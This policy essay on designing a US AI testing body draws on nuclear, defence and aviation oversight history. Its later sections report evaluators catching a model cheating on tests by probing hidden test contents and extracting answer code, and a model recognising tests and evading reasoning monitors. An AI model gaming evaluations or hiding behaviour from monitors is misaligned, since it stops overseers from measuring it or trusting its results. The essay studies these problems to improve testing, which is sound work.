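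The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber and, unusually for a joint committee, could send bills to the floor. It had the power to force reform, but most of its leaders wanted more reactors sooner. By the 1960s they strongly supported the breeder reactor.

The worst dispute was about emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, the chain reaction stops, but the fuel still gives off heat. At first this is about 7% of full power. A reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat would still produce about 200, enough to melt the fuel unless an emergency system quickly supplied more water. By 1967 new reactors were so large that the commission could no longer count on the buildings around them to contain a melted core. Safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at a realistic scale.

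The commission's regulators wanted large experiments, but its reactor development division, which Milton Shaw ran from 1964, controlled the money for safety research. Shaw's main project was the breeder reactor, and he thought manufacturers could look after ordinary reactors. The biggest planned experiment, in which researchers would simulate a broken pipe in a small working reactor in Idaho, fell years behind.

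Meanwhile, researchers in Idaho used a much smaller model with electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. In tests in late 1970 and early 1971, about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in size and layout, so the tests didn't prove that real systems would fail, but the regulators had no better experiment to rely on.

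The commission issued interim rules in June 1971 and then held 125 days of hearings on them. Engineers from laboratories the commission funded testified that they doubted the calculations behind the rules. The final rules, issued in December 1973, were somewhat stricter. For instance, they lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

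The commission's new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had by then taken safety research away from Shaw's division, and Shaw had left. In October 1974 Congress abolished the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and got its own research office, while a new energy agency took over reactor development and weapons. Congress made the change partly for safety and partly because, after the 1973 oil embargo, politicians wanted a single agency to develop every kind of energy.

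### Whether promotion or funding was at fault

The Atomic Energy Commission funded and regulated the same technology, but its regulators had too little control over the money for tests, so its record is a weaker warning against a combined body than it seems. Shaw controlled that money, and every dollar he spent on testing emergency cooling was one he couldn't spend on the breeder. A bad result might also have slowed sales of the reactors the commission was promoting. In 1961 the commission gave its regulators a separate chain of command but left the research money with the developers, and the shortage of tests continued. The 1974 law separated regulation from promotion and gave the regulators a research budget, which brought testing and funding closer together.

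After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the earlier promotional philosophy still influenced the new regulator's work. Many of its staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission. Regulatory staff had also been overstretched, and would have struggled under any structure, because their caseload grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970 while their numbers grew by only about half.

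The large Idaho experiment finally ran on nuclear fuel in December 1978. The fuel stayed cooler than the computer models had predicted, so Shaw may have been right that ordinary reactors could survive a broken pipe. But the government had licensed dozens of plants before it had that evidence.

Paying for tests therefore creates little conflict of interest for an AI body unless it also has a stake in the models. Suppose the body gave Corvid, the hypothetical developer, cheap time on a supercomputer to train Corvid 5 and then tested the model. A bad result would embarrass the people who had approved the subsidy. A levy on developers' revenue could create a similar but milder interest, since the body's income would grow with their sales.

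No existing department is free of this conflict. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put the Energy Department in charge of testing, but that department is the successor to the agency that took over reactor development, and Transformer points out that it has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, which is one reason some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI elsewhere. CAISI's task of resisting foreign regulation is also closer to promotion than to testing, but Congress could remove that task without moving the office.

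### Commerce's testers in 1953 and 2026

In the early 1950s a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie, sold a powder called AD-X2 that was supposed to revive dying car batteries. The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) compared treated batteries with untreated ones and found no benefit. In February 1953 the Post Office barred Ritchie's company from receiving mail, relying on the bureau's work.

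Sinclair Weeks, the new commerce secretary, sided with Ritchie. Many customers had said the powder worked, and Weeks complained that the bureau ignored the marketplace. In March he forced its director, Allen Astin, to resign. Hundreds of the bureau's staff threatened to leave, and scientists elsewhere protested. Weeks then let Astin stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the tests, and in August he agreed to keep him permanently. The academy's committee reported in the autumn that the bureau's work was sound and the powder had no merit. Astin ran the bureau until 1969.

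No law had protected him. He kept his job largely because outside scientists could judge his tests, and anyone could buy a battery and a packet of AD-X2 and repeat them. Nobody outside the government could repeat a test of an unreleased AI model unless the developer gave them access or the law required it to.

The same department replaced another head of testing in April 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost the job of running CAISI after four days. The White House had him removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report relayed by MeriTalk. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gives the Commerce Department's milder version, citing sources who said that the department chose somebody else while Burns was still onboarding. A recent employee of a developer has a conflict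 of interest when testing its models, but the department could have kept Burns out of tests of Anthropic's models.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST director Arvind Raman also became acting head of CAISI, CyberScoop reported. In mid-August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, complained to the commerce secretary that the office still had no permanent leader.

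The administration also limited what the public could read. In May, the Commerce Department took down the part of its website describing CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer. A month later, the administration banned publication of CAISI's model assessments. Khanna objected in particular that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A wish to protect American developers wouldn't explain withholding those findings.

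None of this seems to have broken a law, because no law establishes CAISI. Such a law would probably help insulate the office from political influence, as Transformer argues, but a Pentagon testing office with a strong statute still lost most of its civilian posts in 2025.

### The Pentagon's testing office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. Congress created it in 1983, after the Senate voted 91 to 5 in favour. The armed services were testing weapons inadequately and Congress wasn't getting the information it needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). Two of the scandals behind the vote involved the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

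The services still run the tests themselves, but the director has a lot of control over them. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* includes the original rules:

- The services could not begin operational tests of a major weapon until the director had approved the plan in writing, including whether the planned funding was adequate.
- The Pentagon could not go beyond limited early production until the director had reported the results to the defense secretary and Congress.
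- Congress had to receive exactly the same report as the secretary, who could add comments but not edit it.

Congress moved these rules to another part of the code in 1989, and they still apply. The director can also take a concern straight to the secretary and is independent of the officials who buy weapons.

The Pentagon's operational testing office is close to a combined body that directs tests run by others. A military service cannot meet its legal duty with a test too small to reveal anything, because the office's director can reject the test's budget as well as its plan. However, the director cannot veto a weapon. It was Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger who decided to cancel the Sergeant York in 1985, after more poor test results, when the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

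### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop work that was redundant or not required by statute. His memo left it with 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times (2025). It also ended contractor support within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

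Accounts of the cut range from just over half of the staff to about three-quarters, because they start from different totals. Military Times put the staff at 94 people before the order, 82 of them civilians. Warren's office cites a figure of 126 authorized civilian positions from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. But the table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89:

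| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of weapons programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Before the staff cuts, the office had about three programmes for each civilian position. With 173 programmes, it had nearly six per position when it had 30 positions, and just under four when it had 45. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests, so the cuts don't explain the whole fall.

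Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed it. GAO concluded that soldiers were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. This conclusion rests partly on interviews with people whose office had just been cut, and GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached troops as a result of the cut.

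Hegseth defended the cuts on grounds of speed. People can also die because testing delayed a weapon by two years. Former defense officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a smaller office might get weapons to troops sooner, at the risk of losing independent oversight. However, Warren's office says that by May 2026 the Pentagon had not justified the reorganization or provided the analysis of its effects that Congress had required.

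Congress responded in the defense law of December 2025, which requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job and bars him from shrinking seven testing programmes before October 2027. The secretary can waive that ban for a programme if the office's director agrees, by sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days. He also makes the first decision about how much money is enough, because he writes the budget request.

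The office's director, Amy Henninger, promised at her 2025 nomination hearing to inform the public "to the maximum extent possible". On 30 July 2026 she moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a network that only people with a military identity card can use. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered facts into a detailed picture of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The concern is reasonable, but many of the reports had been public for years and copies surely exist.

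Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) describes putting the reports online as a legal obligation. The passage Warren's office quotes is narrower and requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version with no controls on its distribution. Putting the old reports behind a login may comply with that passage, but it defeats the purpose of having an unrestricted version.

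### The president's power of removal

Congress used to protect the heads of some agencies by allowing the president to remove them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, had this protection. Trump dismissed the two Democratic members in March 2025 without giving such a reason, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

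On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will, because they exercise executive power on his behalf. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. Dozens of other boards and commissions have similar protections, which now look very weak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

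The Court did not fully define executive power, but it said an agency exercises that power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties. An order to Corvid to hand over Corvid 5, with a fine for refusing, would almost certainly count. The president could therefore dismiss the heads of a combined body at any time, even if its statute said otherwise.

Congress might still be able to shield a laboratory that only studied models and reported on them, while a different agency forced developers to hand the models over. The laboratory would gain independence, but it would lose testing authority and depend on the other agency for access to the models.

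The Court also left open whether the president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", whom a department head appoints and supervises. Earlier rulings had let Congress protect some of them if their duties were limited. A chief scientist who chose the test methods and signed the reports, but made no policy, might qualify for that protection. But it might not hold, since the reasoning in *Slaughter* could easily extend to such officers.

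The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the main exception. In a separate case decided the same day, the Court upheld the Fed governors' protection from removal because of the bank's distinct history, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had fired a governor without first letting her argue her case. On either reading, a new AI agency could not claim a history like the central bank's.

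A good argument for presidential control is that a body that can hold up an industry's products should answer to somebody voters can remove. The Court also argued that agencies free of the president often just become more subservient to Congress. The Atomic Energy Commission is a fair example, since its joint committee in Congress wanted reactors built faster. But voters can judge a president's interventions only if they hear about them, and at CAISI the public could no longer read most of the test reports.

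Other countries can offer stronger protection. In Britain, the chancellor needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to dismiss a leading member of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster. Parliament could protect the head of an AI testing body in the same way, although a later Parliament could change the law. The US Supreme Court struck down a similar American rule in 1926, when it held that a president did not need the Senate's consent to fire a postmaster.

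### Fixed terms and boards

A fixed term by itself now gives officials in the United States little protection from dismissal. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. A duty to explain a dismissal is a more modest safeguard but probably more durable. If the president removes the Pentagon's testing director, he must tell both houses of Congress why, a rule that did not apply to Burns. He could give a bad reason, but Congress would have it on record.

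Protecting the director would not have saved the Pentagon office, because it lost its staff. The order removed nearly all of its senior civil servants, and GAO found that these deputies had kept the office running when administrations and directors changed. A testing body would need protection for its senior technical staff as well as its head. Congress may be returning to the subject, since a House defense bill for fiscal 2027 has a section on the office's deputy directors, according to BillSponsor.

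Congress can still require a board to have a quorum, or more than a simple majority, before acting. The Congressional Research Service suggests both as ways to limit a president's influence but warns that they can leave an agency slow or unable to act. Empty seats seriously hampered the Election Assistance Commission in this way.

Such rules can prevent rash decisions, but they also make it easier to stop the board from acting at all. Suppose a testing body has five members, three from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to publish a report. The body finds a dangerous fault in Corvid 5, and the president wants to keep it secret. He can dismiss the two opposition members, leaving too few votes to publish the report.

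If the law instead required the staff to publish each report after 30 days unless four members voted to delay it, the same dismissals would leave too few members to delay it. A president could still replace the whole board or order the staff not to comply, but he would have to do so openly. Congress could treat money and access the same way, by letting approved tests go ahead unless a large majority of the board voted to stop them.

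### Money and duties written into law

Multi-year funding would keep a testing body running through a government shutdown and make it easier to offer people permanent jobs. It would not have stopped the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office, because the defense secretary made them. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million specifically to oversee more of the programmes that use a faster route to production. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such programmes.

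No statute expressly required the office to oversee those programmes, and its staff feared that the services would use the faster route to avoid tests. GAO asked whether Congress should make the requirement explicit. The order required the office to drop its non-statutory work, so duties set by statute were presumably safer. A similar order could have covered everything CAISI does.

A law could list the tests the body must run on each covered model and set a minimum number of technical staff. Both requirements would go out of date, so the body would need a way to replace old tests with better ones. But a secretary who wanted to cut the staff below the minimum would have to break the law or ask Congress to change it.

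### A duty to publish

A duty to publish is useful because it works before anybody has lost a job. If it had existed in 1956, the advisers' warning about the reactor near Detroit would have been public before the commission granted the permit. But the Pentagon's reports show that an agency can take its own website down, and Congress can respond mainly with letters, hearings and its control over money.

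A statute could make the duty harder to evade by requiring the body to send the same full report to the secretary and the relevant committees of Congress at the same time, as the 1983 law did for weapons. The committees would then know what any redaction covered and could object to it. The statute could also let outsiders sue for a public version if it was late.

Some results will have to stay secret, such as a working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a sensible rule that the contents of a record of a decision about AI may be secret, but never its existence. For Corvid 5, the body would publish at least the date of the test, the type of risk and whether it had recommended changes. Customers would then know to ask questions, and an official could not deny that the test took place.

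### A separate investigator

None of these safeguards would catch a test that the body had designed badly. Congress assigned aviation accident investigations to the National Transportation Safety Board, which does not certify aircraft and can recommend changes but not order them. It can therefore criticize the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and orders changes.

In June 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner burst open over Windsor, Ontario, and the crew barely landed the plane. Within weeks the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that the FAA require a change to the door's lock. The FAA instead accepted an informal promise from the manufacturer to fix the aircraft. In March 1974 a door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. The board's recommendation left a public record of what the FAA had known. Later that year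 Congress made the board fully independent of the Transportation Department.

An investigator of AI incidents could examine cases such as the Hugging Face breach and ask whether the testing body should have foreseen them. It would need legal access to logs from both the developer and the testers, and probably a small permanent staff who could borrow specialists after an incident. It should also investigate accidents caused by the testing body's own tests, because that body would otherwise be judging itself.

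The investigator would also be exposed to political interference. Trump removed the transportation board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The board might have a better claim to protection from such removals than the FTC, since most of its work is investigation, but it also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, and the Court treats deciding cases within an agency as executive power. Even so, a president who wanted to suppress a finding about Corvid 5 would have to interfere with two agencies, and the second would have good reason to report interference with the first.

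## Keeping up with a fast-moving technology

A testing body with a secure income, a right of access and honest leaders could still test for last year's dangers, because its budget, rules and hiring follow government timetables while the models change every few weeks.

### Government time and AI time

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one measure, for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for a third as long, according to Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median of about seven weeks at the top.

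OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It launched an improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An agency that began a 180-day rulemaking on the day of the first launch would still have had more than three months left at the second.

The models' abilities are also growing quickly. METR, the non-profit evaluator, tracks this with a measure called the "time horizon". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model should succeed a given share of the time, usually half. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving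 rapidly*. The Information put the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and said that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

The table shows how much the horizon would grow during four government processes if it kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Process | Approximate length | Growth in task length meanwhile |
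|---|---|---|
| Review before release | 30 days | 1.2 times |
| Hiring a federal employee | 100 days | 1.9 times |
| Writing a rule | 180 days | 3.1 times |
| Getting money through the annual budget, from first plans to the start of the fiscal year | 18 months | 32 times |

The budget process is by far the slowest. Officials who began planning for fiscal 2027 in the spring of 2025 had to guess the cost of testing before OpenAI had released GPT-5.

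However, doublings of the horizon do not all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Naam's more basic objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that METR's chart greatly overstates what models can do in real work, because testers prefer tasks with a clear right answer. OpenAI's internal data supports him. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Even the longer tasks are far shorter than a work week. But the completion rate for the shorter tasks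 was 23% in March, so it doubled in about the time a government needs to write one rule.

### Tests that wear out

A hard test can become too easy in about a year. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of that tier. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (Latent.Space, 2026). It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles on which no leading model had reached 1% in March. That score came from a setup using features OpenAI had designed, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, measured 62.7% with its standard software. Even with the lower score, the test has much less room to measure progress than it had in March.

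Once every leading model scores close to 100% on a test, the test can no longer show which model is most capable or whether a new one is better. Testers therefore need a steady supply of new tests. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Epoch AI started tracking nine more benchmarks in June and another 13 soon afterwards. An AI testing body would have to update its tests faster than the Election Assistance Commission updated its voting-machine standard, whose first revision took more than nine years.

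New tests also tend to take longer to run. Epoch AI and METR built one, MirrorCode, in which a model spends weeks rebuilding real programs from scratch. The best model had scored 56% by July. A body with a 30-day limit might not have time to repeat such a test if something went wrong.

Changing the tasks can also change the result. METR's estimate of 89 days came from a revised set of tasks, while the old set gave 109 days. METR thinks the two sets probably differ slightly in difficulty and so track slightly different trends. If a law imposed stricter duties on models above a certain horizon, a developer could reasonably ask which version of the test applied.

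### Why METR distrusted its own measurements

Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). By mid-2026 the best models could do most of them, so the few longer tasks had a large influence on the result. METR considers that task set unreliable for measurements above 16 hours.

Cheating made it much harder for METR (2026) to estimate the ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

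| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

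None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is obviously right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model for a different skill, and discarding it removes data from the long tasks, where METR has the least. If a legal duty began at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold if cheating counted as failure and above it under the other two methods. The testing body would have to publish its scoring rule before the test, because the developer would otherwise argue for whichever rule gave the lowest number.

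METR concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied. A public body would want the power to check such scores itself.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

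A pass is weaker evidence of safety when models can recognise the test, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have a dangerous tendency, and that a test exposes eight of those 10 when they don't recognise it. The test never fails a safe model. Of the 92 models that pass, two are dangerous, or about 2%. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, it exposes only four, and six of the 96 that pass are dangerous, or about 6%. If all 10 recognise it, every model passes and 10% of them are dangerous, the same share as before the test, so the body learns nothing for the money it spent.

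A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less when it demonstrates a dangerous skill. If Corvid 5 takes over a simulated network, it clearly can do so, whether or not it knew the network was fake. Reassuring results are more doubtful, because a model that fails to break in may have held back, and one that behaves well may have noticed that it was being tested.

METR has the same worry. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected it and shared information about incidents. If later models misbehave much less, they may have become more trustworthy or may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot tell which from ordinary testing before release, and need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

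### How many teams a deadline needs

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Developers release 30 covered models a year, each evaluation takes one team six weeks, and a team works 48 weeks a year, so each team can complete eight evaluations. Three teams complete 24 and end the year with a backlog of six. Because they complete two evaluations a month, the next model to arrive would wait about three months for its evaluation to start. Five teams could complete 40 and would normally keep up.

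The assumption of 30 releases is realistic. Epoch AI's table lists at least 32 models that five American developers released between July 2025 and June 2026, though some are small versions that a law might exempt.

With a 60-day deadline, a model can wait at most 18 days for its 42-day evaluation to start. With three teams, the wait exceeds this limit after about two and a half months. If the teams keep taking models in order and finish every evaluation, only about six of the year's 30 models get a result in time. If they drop a model whenever they can't meet its deadline, they can complete about 24 on time, but the other six go untested. Under a default release rule, the body would do better to drop some models, and it would need a public way of choosing which ones, such as testing the most capable first.

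Five teams could still miss the deadline in a busy month. Epoch AI's table lists at least six American releases in April 2026. If developers had submitted each of the six for testing on its release date, five idle teams would have taken the first five, and the sixth would have waited 21 days for a team and received its result 63 days after submission.

The sum also depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models launched together: Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as highly capable in hacking and biology, so one launch could require one evaluation or three. Updates raise the same question, as the table shows.

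| What the body must do in a year | Team-weeks | Teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate 30 releases | 180 | 4 |
| Evaluate 30 releases and give each one update a two-week check | 240 | 5 |
| Evaluate 30 releases and 30 updates in full | 360 | 8 |
| Evaluate three models at each of 30 launches | 540 | 12 |

Khan argues that the government could do the assessments itself because there are only about five frontier developers, but concedes that the volume could grow as developers release more versions and use them internally in more ways. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to the workload. In its June framework, OpenAI sensibly asks for clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation, but somebody must first check whether an update has crossed one. The two-week check in the table is a compromise that would probably catch a large jump in hacking skill but could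 easily miss a change that shows only after long use.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An overstretched tester can also clear its backlog by letting the developer do the testing. The FAA has relied on private help for decades because it has too few engineers to check every part of every new aircraft. Under Organization Designation Authorization, it authorizes companies such as Boeing to do some of this work. The company pays the employees who do it, but they act for the FAA when they approve a design or a test result. At the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, and the FAA office that supervised them had a staff of about 45.

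Boeing split the approval of the MAX into certification plans, each covering part of the aircraft, and the FAA decided which to keep and which to delegate to Boeing's unit. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 plans in January 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The aircraft included MCAS, software that pushed the nose down in certain conditions. Boeing originally designed it to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software work at low speeds too. Key FAA staff didn't know about or understand the change. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

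An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, and that its office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists. A House committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had failed to pass on concerns. It also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of those employees said they had felt undue pressure.

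Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed, a job the FAA had not delegated. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. More staff would have helped the FAA understand MCAS, but would not have made its managers act on the estimate.

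Congress changed the system in December 2020 but didn't abolish it. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it, and can fine companies that interfere with them. Manufacturers have to disclose more about critical systems. Before the FAA delegates decisions about certain new and critical features, it must check the assumptions behind those features, including how pilots will react. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the same law found that Boeing's arrangement still made it possible to retaliate against employees who act for the FAA.

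An AI testing body with three teams and 30 releases to test might let Corvid's staff run some of the tests on Corvid 5. This could work reasonably well for routine tests with published methods, if the body repeated some of them. But the body should run tests of new abilities itself and require Corvid to report any change made after an evaluation, since Boeing made the most dangerous change to MCAS late in development. It could also send overflow work to the federally funded research centers that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors. Centers such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory already have secure facilities and technical staff, though an extra assessor would add time and cost.

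### Remedies and their costs

Congress could let the body change, by rule, which models it covers. Epoch AI's estimates show why a fixed compute threshold isn't enough. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, below the threshold of 10^26 in most American laws and bills. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 but scored slightly lower than GPT-5 on the capabilities index. Epoch AI calls both compute figures speculative. It is more confident in its figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored almost the same as GPT-5 with 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's lower threshold.

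Each revision would take perhaps six months of staff time that could otherwise go to testing models, and would leave developers less certain about their future duties. Khan points out that the most technically capable companies can also lobby a body every time it updates its standards. Binding rules therefore need public consultation and published reasons, which slow them down further. A law could shorten the gap in coverage by letting the body cover a single model for 180 days while it writes the rule.

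Higher pay would help with hiring. The Great American AI Act would have let CAISI pay some technical experts more than normal government limits allow, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Paying 50 testers $200,000 each above the usual scale would cost an extra $10 million a year, as much as CAISI's whole appropriation for fiscal 2026. The body would also need rules on conflicts of interest, because many good candidates would come from developers and might want to return. If a former Anthropic researcher weren't allowed to work on Anthropic's models for a year, for instance, the body would be paying a high salary to someone who couldn't do some of its most important tests.

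A reserve like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose would let the body pay for extra tests within weeks. In the capacity example, six extra evaluations at an invented price of $1.5 million each would need a reserve of $9 million. In a quiet year that money would go unspent, and appropriators might well take it back. The reserve also cannot supply trained testers at short notice, so the body would have to sign contracts with outside laboratories in advance and probably pay a fee to keep them available.

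With continuous access, the body would depend less on a short test at release. METR tried something close to this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Four researchers spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They also estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, which no single pre-release test could have shown. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

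But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions, but the public has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

The project took 44 person-weeks to study one question at one company. Anthropic has also agreed to embed six METR staff. If a public body placed six evaluators at each of five developers, it would need 30 experts before staffing any team for release tests. If it rotated them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its inspectors, it would also lose some of their knowledge each time.

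Releases are also a poor trigger for testing when developers use powerful models internally first. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup was higher than the 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. A law that covered internal use would reveal such progress earlier.

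Covering internal models would intrude much further into a company's research, and the law would have to define when an experiment counts as use. If 30 internal models a year each got a two-week check, the body would need another 60 team-weeks, or one and a quarter teams. Compulsory reports would take less staff time. OpenAI says laboratories should have to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI development. But the companies would collect this information themselves, so the body would still need to check some of it.

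Automated testing could save a lot of labour. If it cut an evaluation from six weeks to four, three teams could complete 36 a year, or 12 each. Agents seem best suited to the repetitive parts of the work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and evaluation, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The body would therefore still need people to invent tests and interpret strange results.

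The body would also need a much larger computing budget. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used AI agents that would cost $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, agents for 50 testers working 240 days a year would cost $28.8 million annually. The body would probably use a developer's model to help test that developer or its rivals, so it would want to use several suppliers and have people check a sample of the work.

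Scheduled reviews of the mandate could deal with changes that no rule anticipated. H.R. 9363 would end CAISI after five years, by which time the leading model would have changed about 37 times if it kept changing every seven weeks. Independent reviewers could check every two years whether the law still covered the right models and whether its deadlines were realistic. Each review would take staff away from testing and give developers another chance to lobby for a narrower mandate. But if the mandate continued unless Congress changed it, a deadlock would leave the body with outdated powers rather than no powers at all.
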